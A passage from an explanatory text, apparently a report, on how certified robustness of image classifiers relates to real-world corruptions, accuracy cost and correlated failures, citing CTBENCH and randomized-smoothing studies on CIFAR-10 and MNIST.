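These proofs still rely on the equations that describe the system, and the controllers usually receive its exact state. A real drone has to estimate its position from imperfect sensors. If it uses a camera, there is again uncertainty about what the camera may see.

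### Evidence from outside the certified set

A certified accuracy is also an estimate based on a sample. The best competition network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If the images a system receives in use resembled the test images, the sampling error would be about one percentage point. But a camera may be out of focus or the weather may be bad, and either can easily change pixels by more than ε. Raising every pixel by 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale makes an image slightly brighter, but this change is ten times the certified distance.

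*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested whether networks with certified training stay more accurate when images are altered by blur, noise and other corruptions. The tests used two collections of such images, MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. None of the networks had been trained on these corruptions. For each type of corruption, the researchers divided a network's accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on the originals.

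Certified training helped networks handle blur, noise and pixelation, but made them more sensitive to changes in brightness and contrast, which affect the whole image. Higher certified accuracy also did not reliably mean better results on corrupted images. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will work in bad weather or with a different camera.

The ratio can also make certified networks look better than they are. At ε = 8/255, the most accurate certified network labelled 54.28% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.27% for an ordinary network. Even if corruption did not affect the certified network at all, the ordinary one would label more corrupted images correctly unless it lost more than 40% of its accuracy. This matters little on handwritten digits, because both kinds of network label about 99% of the originals correctly.

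Randomized smoothing has similar problems. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) gives results for five levels of corruption on CIFAR-10-C. From the mildest level to the most severe, the accuracy of a basic smoothed classifier fell from 68.6% to 59.6%, and the average distance it could certify fell from 0.392 to 0.298.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that certified distances were much smaller for corruptions that change gradually across an image than for fine-grained noise. Networks trained against attacks, but without certificates, still did well on the gradually corrupted images, so these images were not simply too hard to recognise.

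Certified networks are less accurate even when compared with networks of the same design. Mao and colleagues trained networks of one design with different methods. At ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained network labelled 78.95% of the original images correctly, and 42.48% under attack. The certified network with the highest accuracy under attack scored 52.71% and 36.11%. Whether the guarantee is worth the lower accuracy depends on how likely attacks are and how much harm ordinary mistakes cause.

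Using several certified networks as backups for each other may not help much. Mao and colleagues compared six of them on 10,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. For 452 of the digits, the verifier could not certify any of the six networks. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be practically no such digits.
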